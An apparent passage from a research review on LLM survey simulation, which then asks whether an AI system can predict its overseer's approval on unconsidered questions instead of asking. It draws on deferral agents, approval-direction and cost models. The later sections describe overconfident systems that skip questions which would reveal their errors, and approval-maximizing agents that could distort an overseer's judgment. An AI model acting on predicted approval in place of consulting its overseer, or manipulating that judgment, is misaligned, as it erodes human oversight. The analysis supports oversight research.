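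The training data, SubPOP, covered 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The researchers tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the GSS. The table shows how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, for the oldest and newest of the four models. The "before" figures come from the best prompt for each model.

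| Predictor | Pew, before | Pew, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Sampling floor | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

The paper reports that training reduced the error by 32 to 46 percent on the Pew questions and 39 to 42 percent on the GSS, though its detailed results imply slightly smaller reductions of 32 to 40 and 34 to 42 percent. After training, the errors were still about three times the sampling floor. Before training, Llama 2 had barely beaten a guess that gave every answer the same share. A current model would probably start with a lower error and might improve less.

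The improvement extended to groups missing from the training data. Fine-tuning removed an average of 47 percent of Llama 2's error above the sampling floor for the 22 training groups, and 45 percent for age groups, none of which were in the training data. Some of this could come from better predictions for Americans in general, but the model also learned something about how groups differ. Unlike the original model, a model trained on only two levels of education reproduced the tendency of people with similar levels of education to give similar answers.

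More training questions would probably reduce the error, but slowly. A quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would lower the error of one model, Mistral, from 0.096 to 0.07. That would take about 80,000 questions, and the error would still be more than twice the floor.

### How new were the test questions?

The test questions were new to the fine-tuned models, but many of their subjects also appeared in the training data. The training data included surveys on gender and leadership, racial attitudes, modern families and the use of personal data. The Pew test questions came from surveys on gender and leadership, race, American families and privacy, among other subjects. Suh and colleagues checked for questions with the same meaning in both sets, but such a check does not remove closely related questions.

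The test also provides little evidence about recent events. Twelve of the 14 Pew surveys that supplied the test questions took place before any of the training surveys, so the models mostly used later opinion to predict earlier opinion. The GSS questions came from a different organization, which makes them a better test of unfamiliar wording, but they date from 2022, within the period the training surveys covered.

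In a small independent test, training on SubPOP made almost no difference. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, trained models on SubPOP and tested them on two Pew questions from 2024, after the last training survey. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions. The trained models' estimated average answers were off by 45 and 33 percent of the real averages, compared with 48 and 31 percent for models given only a demographic description and no SubPOP training. Two questions are too few to show how well SubPOP training works in general, but this result is a reason not to assume that the gains apply to every new question.

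In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several degrees of novelty. They collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 American experiments. They trained models on individual answers instead of group shares. A model can still learn the distribution of answers this way, because the training data include many people with similar traits who answered differently.

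The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Errors are again distances along the answer scale. A "condition" is one version of the text or situation that researchers present to participants in an experiment.

| What was new in the test | Error before | Error after | Sampling floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition in a study the model had trained on | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.090 |
| A question in a study the model had trained on | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.086 |
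| A whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

The error fell by 65 percent for new conditions, 44 percent for new questions and 30 percent for new studies. Training on written explanations of the answers as well increased the first two reductions to 71 and 49 percent. New conditions were the easiest to predict because the training data included people's answers to the same question under other conditions. Those answers showed roughly how common each response was, so the model only had to predict how the new condition would change this. Kim and Lee found a similar advantage when their model had answers to the same question from other years.

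New studies were not clearly harder than new questions, though. Their sampling floor was higher, so training could remove less of the error, but it reduced the error above the floor by about 70 percent in both cases. However, all the studies came from one program that runs social science experiments on representative samples of Americans, so even a new study probably resembled some of the training studies in format and subject.

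Fine-tuning was also only modestly better than a good prompt. The best fine-tuned model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had an error of 0.151 on new studies, 26 percent lower than before fine-tuning. GPT-4o without fine-tuning had an error of 0.174, or 0.161 when the prompt included real answers to similar questions.

Training Qwen2.5 to match the distribution made its predictions for individual people worse. Its accuracy fell from 72.9 to 69.5, on a scale where 100 means every answer is exactly right. Kolluri and colleagues also trained a version to prefer a person's real answer to someone else's. This raised individual accuracy to 74.0 but matched the distribution less well, with an error of 0.181. The best training method therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to predict a group or a particular person. Ahnert and colleagues found a similar trade-off between methods of getting an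 answer from a model.

### Correcting the simulation with a small sample

Fine-tuning on old questions cannot reveal whether the model is wrong about a new one. Asking some people the new question can. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses their answers to correct the simulated average:

estimate = average prediction for the large sample + average of (human answer − prediction) for the people asked

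Suppose a simulation predicts that 62 percent of a large sample will say yes to a question. Researchers then ask it of 200 randomly chosen members of that sample. The model predicted that 60 percent of these 200 would say yes, but only 48 percent did. The predictions for this group were 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full sample is 62 − 12, or 50 percent.

The model predicted 60 percent support among the 200 people and 62 percent in the large sample. This suggests that the 200 happened to be a little less favorable than average, so the method raises their result by 2 points, from 48 percent to 50.

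The correction works for any kind of new question because it measures the model's error on the question itself. But it needs a random sample, or one that researchers can weight to match the population. Otherwise it carries over the sample's bias. It corrects only the average, so researchers would still not know which individual predictions were wrong.

### How much the predictions add

The 2-point adjustment is useful only if the model's predictions are higher for people who are more likely to say yes. If they aren't, the difference between 60 and 62 is noise. Researchers can therefore weight the predictions by λ, which makes the estimate in this example 48 + λ(62 − 60). Setting λ to 0 removes the predictions from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula.

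To find the best weight, let y be a person's answer, ŷ the model's prediction and n the number of people asked. If the model makes a very large number of predictions, their average has almost no random error, and the variance of the estimate is

Var(y − λŷ) / n = [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, ŷ) + λ² Var(ŷ)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, ŷ) / Var(ŷ). Substituting that weight gives

Var(y)(1 − r²) / n

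where r is the correlation between people's answers and the predictions. An ordinary poll of n people has a variance of Var(y)/n, so n human answers with predictions are worth about n/(1 − r²) answers without them.

| Correlation r | Increase in effective sample | What 200 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 267 |
| 0.8 | 178% | 556 |

The Columbia digital twins had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they represented. Using predictions that weak would help a pollster only as much as interviewing eight more people. Doubling the value of the sample would take a correlation of about 0.71.

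A poorly chosen weight can make the result less precise than an ordinary poll. If the predictions vary as much as the real answers and r is 0.2, a weight of 1 increases the variance by 60 percent, so 200 answers would give only as much precision as 125 in an ordinary poll.

Krsteski and colleagues found both problems in practice. They tested small or low-cost models on the two Pew questions and on a survey of how many calories people eat, using 100 human answers each time. Without correction, the simulation methods had average errors of 35 to 86 percent of the true value. With the best weight, the errors fell to between 3 and 5 percent. But the predictions increased the effective sample by only 1 to 14 percent, so an ordinary poll of the same 100 people would have been nearly as accurate. With the weight fixed at 1, every method was less accurate on average than the human answers alone and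 reduced the effective sample by 32 to 43 percent.

A correction can also make a good estimate worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 4. They used 74 people's answers to correct the predictions for everyone else. The real average rating for false claims was 2.04. The correction moved one simulation's estimate closer to that average, from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved another's further away, from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected estimates were probably similar because both depended mostly on the same 74 people, who seem to have found the false claims slightly more believable than average. Researchers would need more human answers to know which simulation was already accurate.

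Researchers also have to decide how to divide their human answers between training and correction. The two uses need different people, because a model that has memorized 74 people's answers will have zero measured error on them even if it is wrong about everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues got better estimates from a fixed number of human answers by using most of them for correction.

Training on a small sample can still improve predictions for individuals. Choi and colleagues tested several methods of predicting each person's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Prompting gave correlations of 0.12 to 0.31 with the real scores. Fine-tuning on data from the 74 people gave 0.17 when the model wrote out its answers, but 0.37 when the researchers added a component that chose directly among the permitted answers. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.37 would increase the effective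 sample by about 16 percent, but researchers would have to survey a second group of people to get that gain.

### Which information about a person helps?

More information about each person might also raise the correlation. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with nine models and 430 members of the Columbia panel. The researchers' employer, Artificial Societies, funded the work.

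The questions were mostly classic tests of judgment, such as whether people keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already spent. Every persona included demographic traits and one of three additions: the person's own short description of who they are, hope to be and feel they ought to be; an AI-written summary of that description; or the summary and the person's earlier survey answers.

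The table shows how each addition changed the average error for five of the models, on a scale where 100 is the largest possible error. Negative figures are improvements, and each figure is the average of two runs.

| Model | Own description | Summary | Summary and earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2.8 | −2.1 | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
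| Llama 4 Scout | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Small | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

Earlier answers were the most useful addition for Gemini and Claude, but they hardly changed GPT's predictions once it had the summary. Llama predicted better from the summary than from the person's own words. Mistral seemed to do worse with any extra information, though this could be due to chance and unanswered questions. Extra information made little difference to the other four models. These differences may arise because stronger models are better at finding the relevant parts of a long profile, but the benchmark did not test this. GPT-5.4 wrote the summaries and Claude Opus 5 checked them, which may have favored the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

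Even the largest improvement was less than 5 points, perhaps because a description of someone's values contains little information about how they would answer a probability puzzle. But knowing people's real coffee habits clearly improved Morris and Leff's predictions about invented drinks. Researchers should therefore choose information relevant to the question, which is harder for a new kind of question. The benchmark results don't establish how well any of these profiles would work on such a question, because the benchmark's data were public and the models may have trained on them.

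### Learning the likely error from past questions

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (June 2026), Tan and Zrnic proposed a method for cases where researchers cannot ask anybody the new question. The method uses the simulation's errors on past questions to estimate how wrong the simulation might be on the new one.

Suppose a pollster has simulated answers to 19 past questions and also has the real answers. For each question, the pollster subtracts the simulated share from the real share. These differences range from −14 to +6 points. If the simulation predicts 62 percent support on a new question, the pollster reports a range from 62 − 14 to 62 + 6, or 48 to 68 percent.

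This range has a 90 percent chance of containing the result of a real survey if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the 20 questions carries no information. The new question then has a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest difference and a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest, which leaves an 18 in 20 chance that its difference lies between those of the old questions. The full method widens the range to allow for sampling error in the surveys. It does not require an accurate simulation, but a worse simulation generally produces a wider range.

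Tan and Zrnic first tested the method on the feeling thermometers that Bisbee and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3.5. They measured the simulation's errors on 33 average ratings from 2016 and used them to set ranges for the same 33 ratings in 2020. These ranges contained the real average 97 percent of the time, above the 85 percent target. Ordinary confidence intervals, which treat the simulated answers as real, contained it only 3 percent of the time. But the typical range was 30 points wide on a 0-to-100 scale, too wide for many practical uses.

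They also used GPT-4o to simulate presidential approval in four regions of the United States on 12 dates. When they used the errors from the first ten dates to set ranges for the last two, those ranges contained every real result. Across all the dates, the ranges for members of the president's own party averaged 44 points wide, about as wide as the range from a random poll of roughly ten people.

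These tests suited the assumption that questions are exchangeable unusually well, because the "new" questions were old questions asked again. A new kind of question could easily violate it. For example, a range learned from many questions like Morris's on approval of Trump would have been far too narrow for his zoning question. The pollster would have had reason to doubt that the questions were exchangeable, because zoning was a newer and less partisan issue.

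If the questions are only roughly exchangeable, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how different they are. For example, a reduction of 30 percentage points would lower a 90 percent guarantee to 60 percent. Nobody can calculate the reduction for a new kind of question without knowing something about the model's errors on such questions, and that information is missing.

Researchers can give more weight to the past questions that seem most relevant, but this works only if there are enough of them. If each question's weight is capped at 1, the weights must add up to at least 19 for a 90 percent range. If the total is lower, as it would be if a researcher judged that none of the past questions resembled the new one, the method returns an unlimited range, which for a percentage means 0 to 100.

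Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the whole set of questions, not each one. If nine in ten questions are familiar and one in ten is new, the ranges could be right for every familiar question, wrong for every new one, and still meet the 90 percent target.

A pollster could make the assumption more plausible by keeping a record of questions that were new when the model first predicted the answers. The next new question would be more like those than like a long-running question about presidential approval. The ranges would probably be wide, because the errors in Morris and Leff's broader study varied so much from question to question. The pollster would also have to keep asking people new questions to build the record.

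## Can a model answer for its overseer on a question no one has considered?

An AI system's overseer is the person whose approval or judgment it should follow. A system that works for one person can ask its overseer new questions, but every question takes up the overseer's time. Suppose an assistant manages someone's appointments, and another company's AI agent asks to read their calendar to arrange a meeting. The overseer has never thought about whether outside agents may do this. The assistant can ask the overseer, refuse the request, or predict the overseer's answer and act on the prediction.

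### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that can hand a decision to a person. The agent considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about the observations and rewards that will follow from its actions, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. If its pessimism setting, β, is 0.95, it selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds 95 percent. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

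At each step, the agent may defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where X is the mentor's calculated reward, Y is the worst-case reward of the agent's own best plan, and Z is a random positive margin.

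Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The proof uses a world-model that matches reality until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can count against this model, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps it in consideration. Causing the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

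Sharing the calendar with an outside agent for the first time would be such an event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably refuse or leave the decision to the mentor, however likely approval seemed. It uses its model of the mentor only to decide whether to defer, and never treats a predicted answer as permission.

This protection discourages harmless new actions as well as harmful ones. Nobody could run the agent with a realistically large set of world-models. The proofs assume that this set includes the true model, and they give no date by which deferring becomes rare. The agent also takes the mentor's choice as given. If the mentor has never thought about sharing calendars, the agent receives a decision but no sign of whether the mentor would stand by it later.

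### Acting on predicted approval

In *Abstract approval-direction*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that relies much more on prediction. The agent chooses the action that its overseer would rate highest "upon reflection". Such an agent would let its overseer switch it off, for example, because the overseer would rate resistance poorly. The overseer could also rate asking a question highly, but the definition does not require the agent to ask.

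A later training method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), draws on this idea. During training, a person rewards each action according to how useful they expect it to be later, and the agent has no other reason to plan ahead. This keeps the agent's strategies within what people can understand and endorse, but people can only rate the kinds of action that come up in training.

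Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* explains how predictions could replace nearly all questions to the overseer. For each decision, the system flips a coin that lands heads, say, 0.001 percent of the time. On heads, the system consults the overseer, who may answer long after the decision. In either case, it acts on its prediction of what the overseer would say if consulted. If the system cannot predict the coin, the decisions that reach the overseer are a random sample of all its decisions, and so a fair test of its average accuracy.

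Christiano argues against reducing the probability to zero because the overseer needs practice and the system may need examples. A sophisticated system might need very few. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. That inference is easy because both the instruction and the plan concern the same risk. It is harder to infer a view on calendar sharing from a past refusal to share a phone's location, because the refusal could reflect a concern for privacy or just a dislike of advertising.

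### Why predictions replace questions

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the burden of asking into the interruption, the time needed to answer, and the delay to the task. They model several agents that share one person, who is only available some of the time. When an agent should ask depends on more than its own uncertainty, because its question may delay another agent's. An agent with other work to do can also benefit from asking early, since it can continue that work while it waits. In simulations, their method of coordinating the agents reduced the burden by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

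The agents in this model can also search past records for the answer. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the records contain it, and each search finds a recorded answer half the time. The first search has a 25 percent chance of success, the second has a 17 percent chance if the first fails, and the third has a 10 percent chance if both fail, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. Records cannot contain the overseer's answer to a question no one has considered, so searching can at best find evidence for a prediction. Wang and colleagues also assume that the person's answer is always correct. This is reasonable when the question is which time zone a sales report should use, but not when the person has yet to form a view.

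Frequent questions can also make the answers less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97 percent of requests for individual actions but reject 39 percent of the plans they review. Most of the individual actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers blocked it about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also found that fatigue affects how closely people monitor agents.

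Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default for many users. The check mainly assesses whether an action is risky, rather than predicting whether the user would approve. But the problems that prompted this change also give developers a reason to predict users' approval instead of asking for it.

A capable system that weighs whether to ask has a further reason not to when it is certain of the overseer's answer, because by its own estimate the answer would add no information. An overconfident system will therefore skip the questions that would reveal its mistakes. It may also fail to learn from acting, since the overseer might not notice what it did.

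### When to act without asking

Let p be the probability that the overseer would approve of an action, L the loss if the system acts and the overseer disapproves, and C the cost of asking. If asking prevents the loss, the system should act without asking when

(1 − p)L < C

Suppose taking an action the overseer would disapprove of causes a loss of 100, and asking first causes a loss of 10. If the system predicts a 95 percent chance of approval, it calculates an expected loss of 5 from acting without asking, so it acts. If the true chance is 70 percent, the expected loss is 30, and it should have asked. The mistaken prediction raises the expected loss by 20.

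The system should ask whenever p is below 1 − C/L, which is 90 percent in this example. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises to 99 percent, and with a loss of 20 it falls to 50 percent. Losses are usually smaller when the overseer can undo the action. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that operate computers and robots, therefore argues that an agent's decision to ask should depend on its confidence and on how harmful and how reversible a mistake would be. The survey also includes the option of gathering more information first. A system can also refuse to act, but the benefit is then lost if the action would have been useful.

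Asking does not always prevent the loss, because the person may give a poor answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for this. After a failure, a robot can either make the repair that matches its own diagnosis or ask a human one question first. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 11, and asking costs 3. If d is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

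acting: 11 − 10d

asking: 6 − 1.5d

These figures imply that the human's answer leads to the right repair 80 percent of the time, leaves the robot to rely on its own diagnosis 15 percent of the time, and leads to the wrong repair 5 percent of the time. The robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 59 percent likely to be right. If the penalty for asking were 10 instead of 3, the robot should never ask.

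The robot's decision depends on its own accuracy, even if a better diagnostic program exists. Likewise, a less accurate model should not stop asking its overseer just because another model could predict the overseer well.

### Why average accuracy cannot justify skipping a new question

A system could be right about whether its overseer would approve in nearly all its decisions and still need to ask about new questions. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, 950 on settled questions and 50 on new ones. The overseer would approve of 98 percent of its choices on the settled questions and 70 percent on the new ones. The loss from a wrong action is again 100, and the loss from asking is 10.

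| Policy | Cost of asking | Loss from wrong actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Ask only about new questions | 500 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Always ask | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The average approval rate is 96.6 percent, above the 90 percent threshold, because it mostly measures settled questions. A developer who looked only at this average would conclude that the system never needs to ask, but never asking would cost 1,000 more than asking about the new questions.

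To follow the better policy, the system has to recognize which questions are new, but it can be fairly imprecise. Each unnecessary question about a settled matter adds 8 to the total, because asking adds 10 and avoids an expected loss of 2. The system could ask 125 of them before losing the whole advantage.

An average can hide a lot about people's permission decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 Americans whether an AI assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. They built a model that predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1 percent of the time, and 94.4 percent of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. Without any of the person's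 earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 percent. Always predicting "share" would have scored 69.3 percent, but would have shared everything people wanted to withhold.

When the model predicted that someone would share, it was right 92.8 percent of the time. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 10, that average would justify acting on every such prediction, because the expected loss of 7.2 is below the cost. But for the fifth of users whose decisions the model predicted worst, these predictions were right only 69.2 percent of the time, so the expected loss was about 31. The researchers identified this group by its errors, so future predictions for the same people would probably be somewhat better. For one user, overall accuracy was 49 percent. This person readily shared data about travel and health but usually refused for finance and shopping, so decisions about one pair were a poor guide to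 decisions about the other.

Even this test favored settled preferences. Participants could choose to always share the data, never share it, or decide this time and be consulted again next time. Wu and colleagues tested their model only on the "always" and "never" answers, so the accuracy figures leave out every case where participants asked to be consulted again. When the task needed the data, participants gave that answer more than half the time on average.

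People may also want a say in a decision even if they would approve of the action, so a high predicted chance of approval does not show that an overseer would accept not being consulted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies standing rules that people write in plain language, including rules that require the agent to ask each time.

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a more extreme failure of average accuracy. It proposes asking a person 1 percent of questions and predicting their answers to the other 99 percent. If developers trained the predictor on randomly generated strings of text, nearly all of the "questions" would be meaningless. The predictor could then answer 99.999 percent of them correctly and still be wrong about every real question. Christiano's solution is to train it on the same kinds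 of question it will have to answer. Tan and Zrnic's error ranges depend on a similar condition, exchangeability, which a new kind of question may violate.

Random checks help only if they include enough new questions. Suppose 5 percent of a system's decisions are new and it consults the overseer on a random 1 percent of all decisions. To be 95 percent confident that the overseer approves of more than 90 percent of its choices on new questions, it would need 29 approvals in a row on such questions, which would take about 58,000 decisions to collect. If it consulted the overseer on only 0.001 percent of decisions, it would take about 58 million. The new questions would also have to be similar enough for one approval rate to describe them all.

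### How much does an overseer resemble a survey respondent?

Survey simulations give some reason to expect that a model would predict an overseer's answers to unconsidered questions poorly. Kim and Lee's model was much less accurate when its data included no one's earlier answers to a question, and an overseer's record likewise contains no answer to an unconsidered question. The Columbia digital twins predicted people's answers in new studies poorly, even with a long record of each person's earlier answers.

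Simulated answers also vary too little, which can look like certainty. Jang and colleagues' tests showed that a model can repeat its most likely answer every time. If a developer asks a model the same question 20 times to estimate its confidence, it could predict approval all 20 times even though its information supports only a 70 percent chance of approval. Asking the model to state a probability is better, but someone would still have to check the stated probabilities against real answers to similar questions.

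Another problem is that an approval-directed agent, which chooses the action with the highest predicted approval, will tend to choose actions whose approval it has overestimated, even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose the overseer would rate each of ten possible actions at 70 out of 100, and the predictions have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 85. Most survey simulations do not have this problem, because a pollster chooses the question without knowing the predicted answer. "Abstract approval-direction" raises a related concern, that training on human ratings could favor actions that distort the judgment of the person who views them.

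However, an overseer should be easier to predict than a survey respondent, because a system could have years of the overseer's messages and decisions, including the reasons for them. Park and colleagues' interviews considerably improved predictions of survey answers, but not of choices in economic games, so a longer record may not help with every new kind of decision.

The overseer can also correct the system. Most survey simulations get no feedback on which of a person's answers they got wrong, but an assistant can learn from each correction. In Wu and colleagues' test, past decisions from one to four of a user's queries raised accuracy from 66.9 to 77.7 percent. Unlike a pollster, an assistant doesn't need a representative sample, because it only has to predict the overseer's answers and can ask the overseer directly.

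Stronger models may also be better at identifying which questions to refer to their overseer. Vivalt's models gave ranges for the results of new experiments, and those ranges contained the actual results nearly as often as they were supposed to. This is promising evidence that a model can estimate its own uncertainty on a new question, though the ranges were for average effects across many people, not one person's approval. But a stronger model does not necessarily make better use of a personal record, as Park and colleagues found when they replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5.

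The survey results are therefore a good reason not to assume that a system can predict its overseer's answer to a new kind of question. But they don't show what p is for a particular overseer, who may be much more or much less predictable than a survey respondent.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Public disagreement is also different from uncertainty about one person. Suppose a survey finds that 70 percent of people would let an outside agent read their calendar. This could mean that 70 percent would always agree and 30 percent would always refuse. It could also mean that everyone is unsure and would agree on 70 percent of occasions, depending on their mood or the wording. If researchers asked again two weeks later, everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 58 percent would in the second.

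If the system knows nothing about its overseer, p is 70 percent in both cases. Asking is more useful in the first case, because the answer reveals a stable view. In the second, the overseer might have given the opposite answer the next day. The reply still counts as permission or refusal, but it is weak evidence of what the overseer would say in future.

Information about the overseer can also move p far from the share of the public that would approve. If the overseer has always refused similar requests, the chance of approval may be close to zero even though 70 percent of the public would approve. Making a simulation reproduce public disagreement could therefore worsen its predictions for one person.

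### Which answer should the model predict?

Better prediction would reduce the system's uncertainty about what the overseer would say, but the overseer may not yet have an answer to a question they have never considered. They might approve if asked now and disapprove after an hour of thought, so even with a perfect predictor, someone would have to decide which answer it should predict.

The first possible target is the answer the overseer would give on the spot. The system can check its prediction by asking, and the decision stays with the actual person rather than an imagined, wiser version of them. But an immediate answer to an unconsidered question may depend on the wording or on how tired the person is, as with Anthropic's testers. If the system chooses the wording, it may also influence the answer it is supposed to follow.

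Christiano instead favors the answer the overseer would give after reflection. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* describes this as what a person would want to happen in the near term if they had a long time to think. It compares this reflection to a chess program's search through many possible continuations before it moves, instead of playing the first move its network produces. The analogy is imperfect because the program's aim of winning stays the same throughout the search, while a person who thinks about a new question may change their mind about what matters.

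The main argument for this target is that people often regret quick answers. Reflection also doesn't have to be endless, because the overseer only has to judge the action using the information available to the system. "Abstract approval-direction" gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can rate the choice by judging, from the AI's own information, where the diamond probably is, without having to find it. Similarly, an overseer could judge the calendar request after learning who runs the outside agent and what it would see, without knowing everything that might follow.

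But reflection does not always lead to a single answer. "Implementing our considered judgment" imagines a person who spends a few days on a question and can consult an oracle, J, that answers any related question. Let R[J] stand for the answers the person would give with the oracle's help. The person's considered judgment is an oracle for which

J = R[J]

so further reflection would not change its answers. A mathematical theorem guarantees that at least one such oracle exists, but there may be several. A stable answer can also be a bad one. Christiano gives the example of a "virus", an answer that would lead the person to give the same answer to every other question.

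Considered answers also take a long time to collect. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* estimates that one slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. It proposes training models on many quick judgments and fewer slow ones, treating the quick ones as imperfect evidence of the slow ones. This works less well when quick judgments are a poor guide to slow ones, which may happen more often on questions no one has considered.

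A model could also report that the overseer has no view yet. This avoids presenting a guess as the overseer's opinion and gives the overseer a chance to form one. The system would still need a safe default, such as refusing until the overseer decides. A system that reports "no view" too readily would also ask too many questions, because some questions the overseer has never considered have predictable answers. For example, an overseer who has never thought about calendar-reading agents might still be certain to refuse if the calendar contains patients' medical appointments.

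The choice of target affects both what the system should predict and how it should ask. Suppose the system correctly predicts a 95 percent chance that the overseer would approve on the spot, but only a 70 percent chance that the overseer would still approve after reflection. The loss of 100 now occurs if the system acts and the overseer would disapprove on reflection. Suppose also that any overseer who would approve on reflection would approve at once, that asking for an immediate answer carries a loss of 10, and that asking for a considered answer carries a loss of 20.

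| Choice | Cost of asking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Ask for an immediate answer | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Ask for a considered answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Asking the overseer immediately is the worst choice, because in 25 of 100 cases the overseer would approve and later regret it. The system should ask only if it also gives the overseer the information and time to think.

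### What survey data could check

Researchers could use surveys to test predictions of on-the-spot answers fairly easily. They would record a model's predictions, ask people the new question and compare the results. By randomly varying the wording, they could also measure how much wording affects the average answer. They could not measure this as well for a single overseer, because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. If they asked again with different wording, the overseer would already have thought about the question.

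To test predictions of considered answers, researchers would have to let people read, discuss and think before answering. "Human in the counterfactual loop" proposes a useful version of this test, which compares a model's prediction and a person's quick answer with the outcome of a long deliberation. If the model's prediction were closer to that outcome, it might deserve more weight than the quick answer. But the result would apply only to that length and type of deliberation. Researchers cannot use a survey to check what someone would conclude after a process nobody has carried out, or to decide how much reflection an overseer's answer should require.

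Researchers could partly check a report that people have no view on a question by asking them whether they had thought about it before and offering a "don't know" option. They could then give people balanced information and see whether their answers change. Large changes would suggest that many people had no firm view, but stable answers would be harder to interpret, because people might be applying a general principle they already held or repeating a quick guess to stay consistent.
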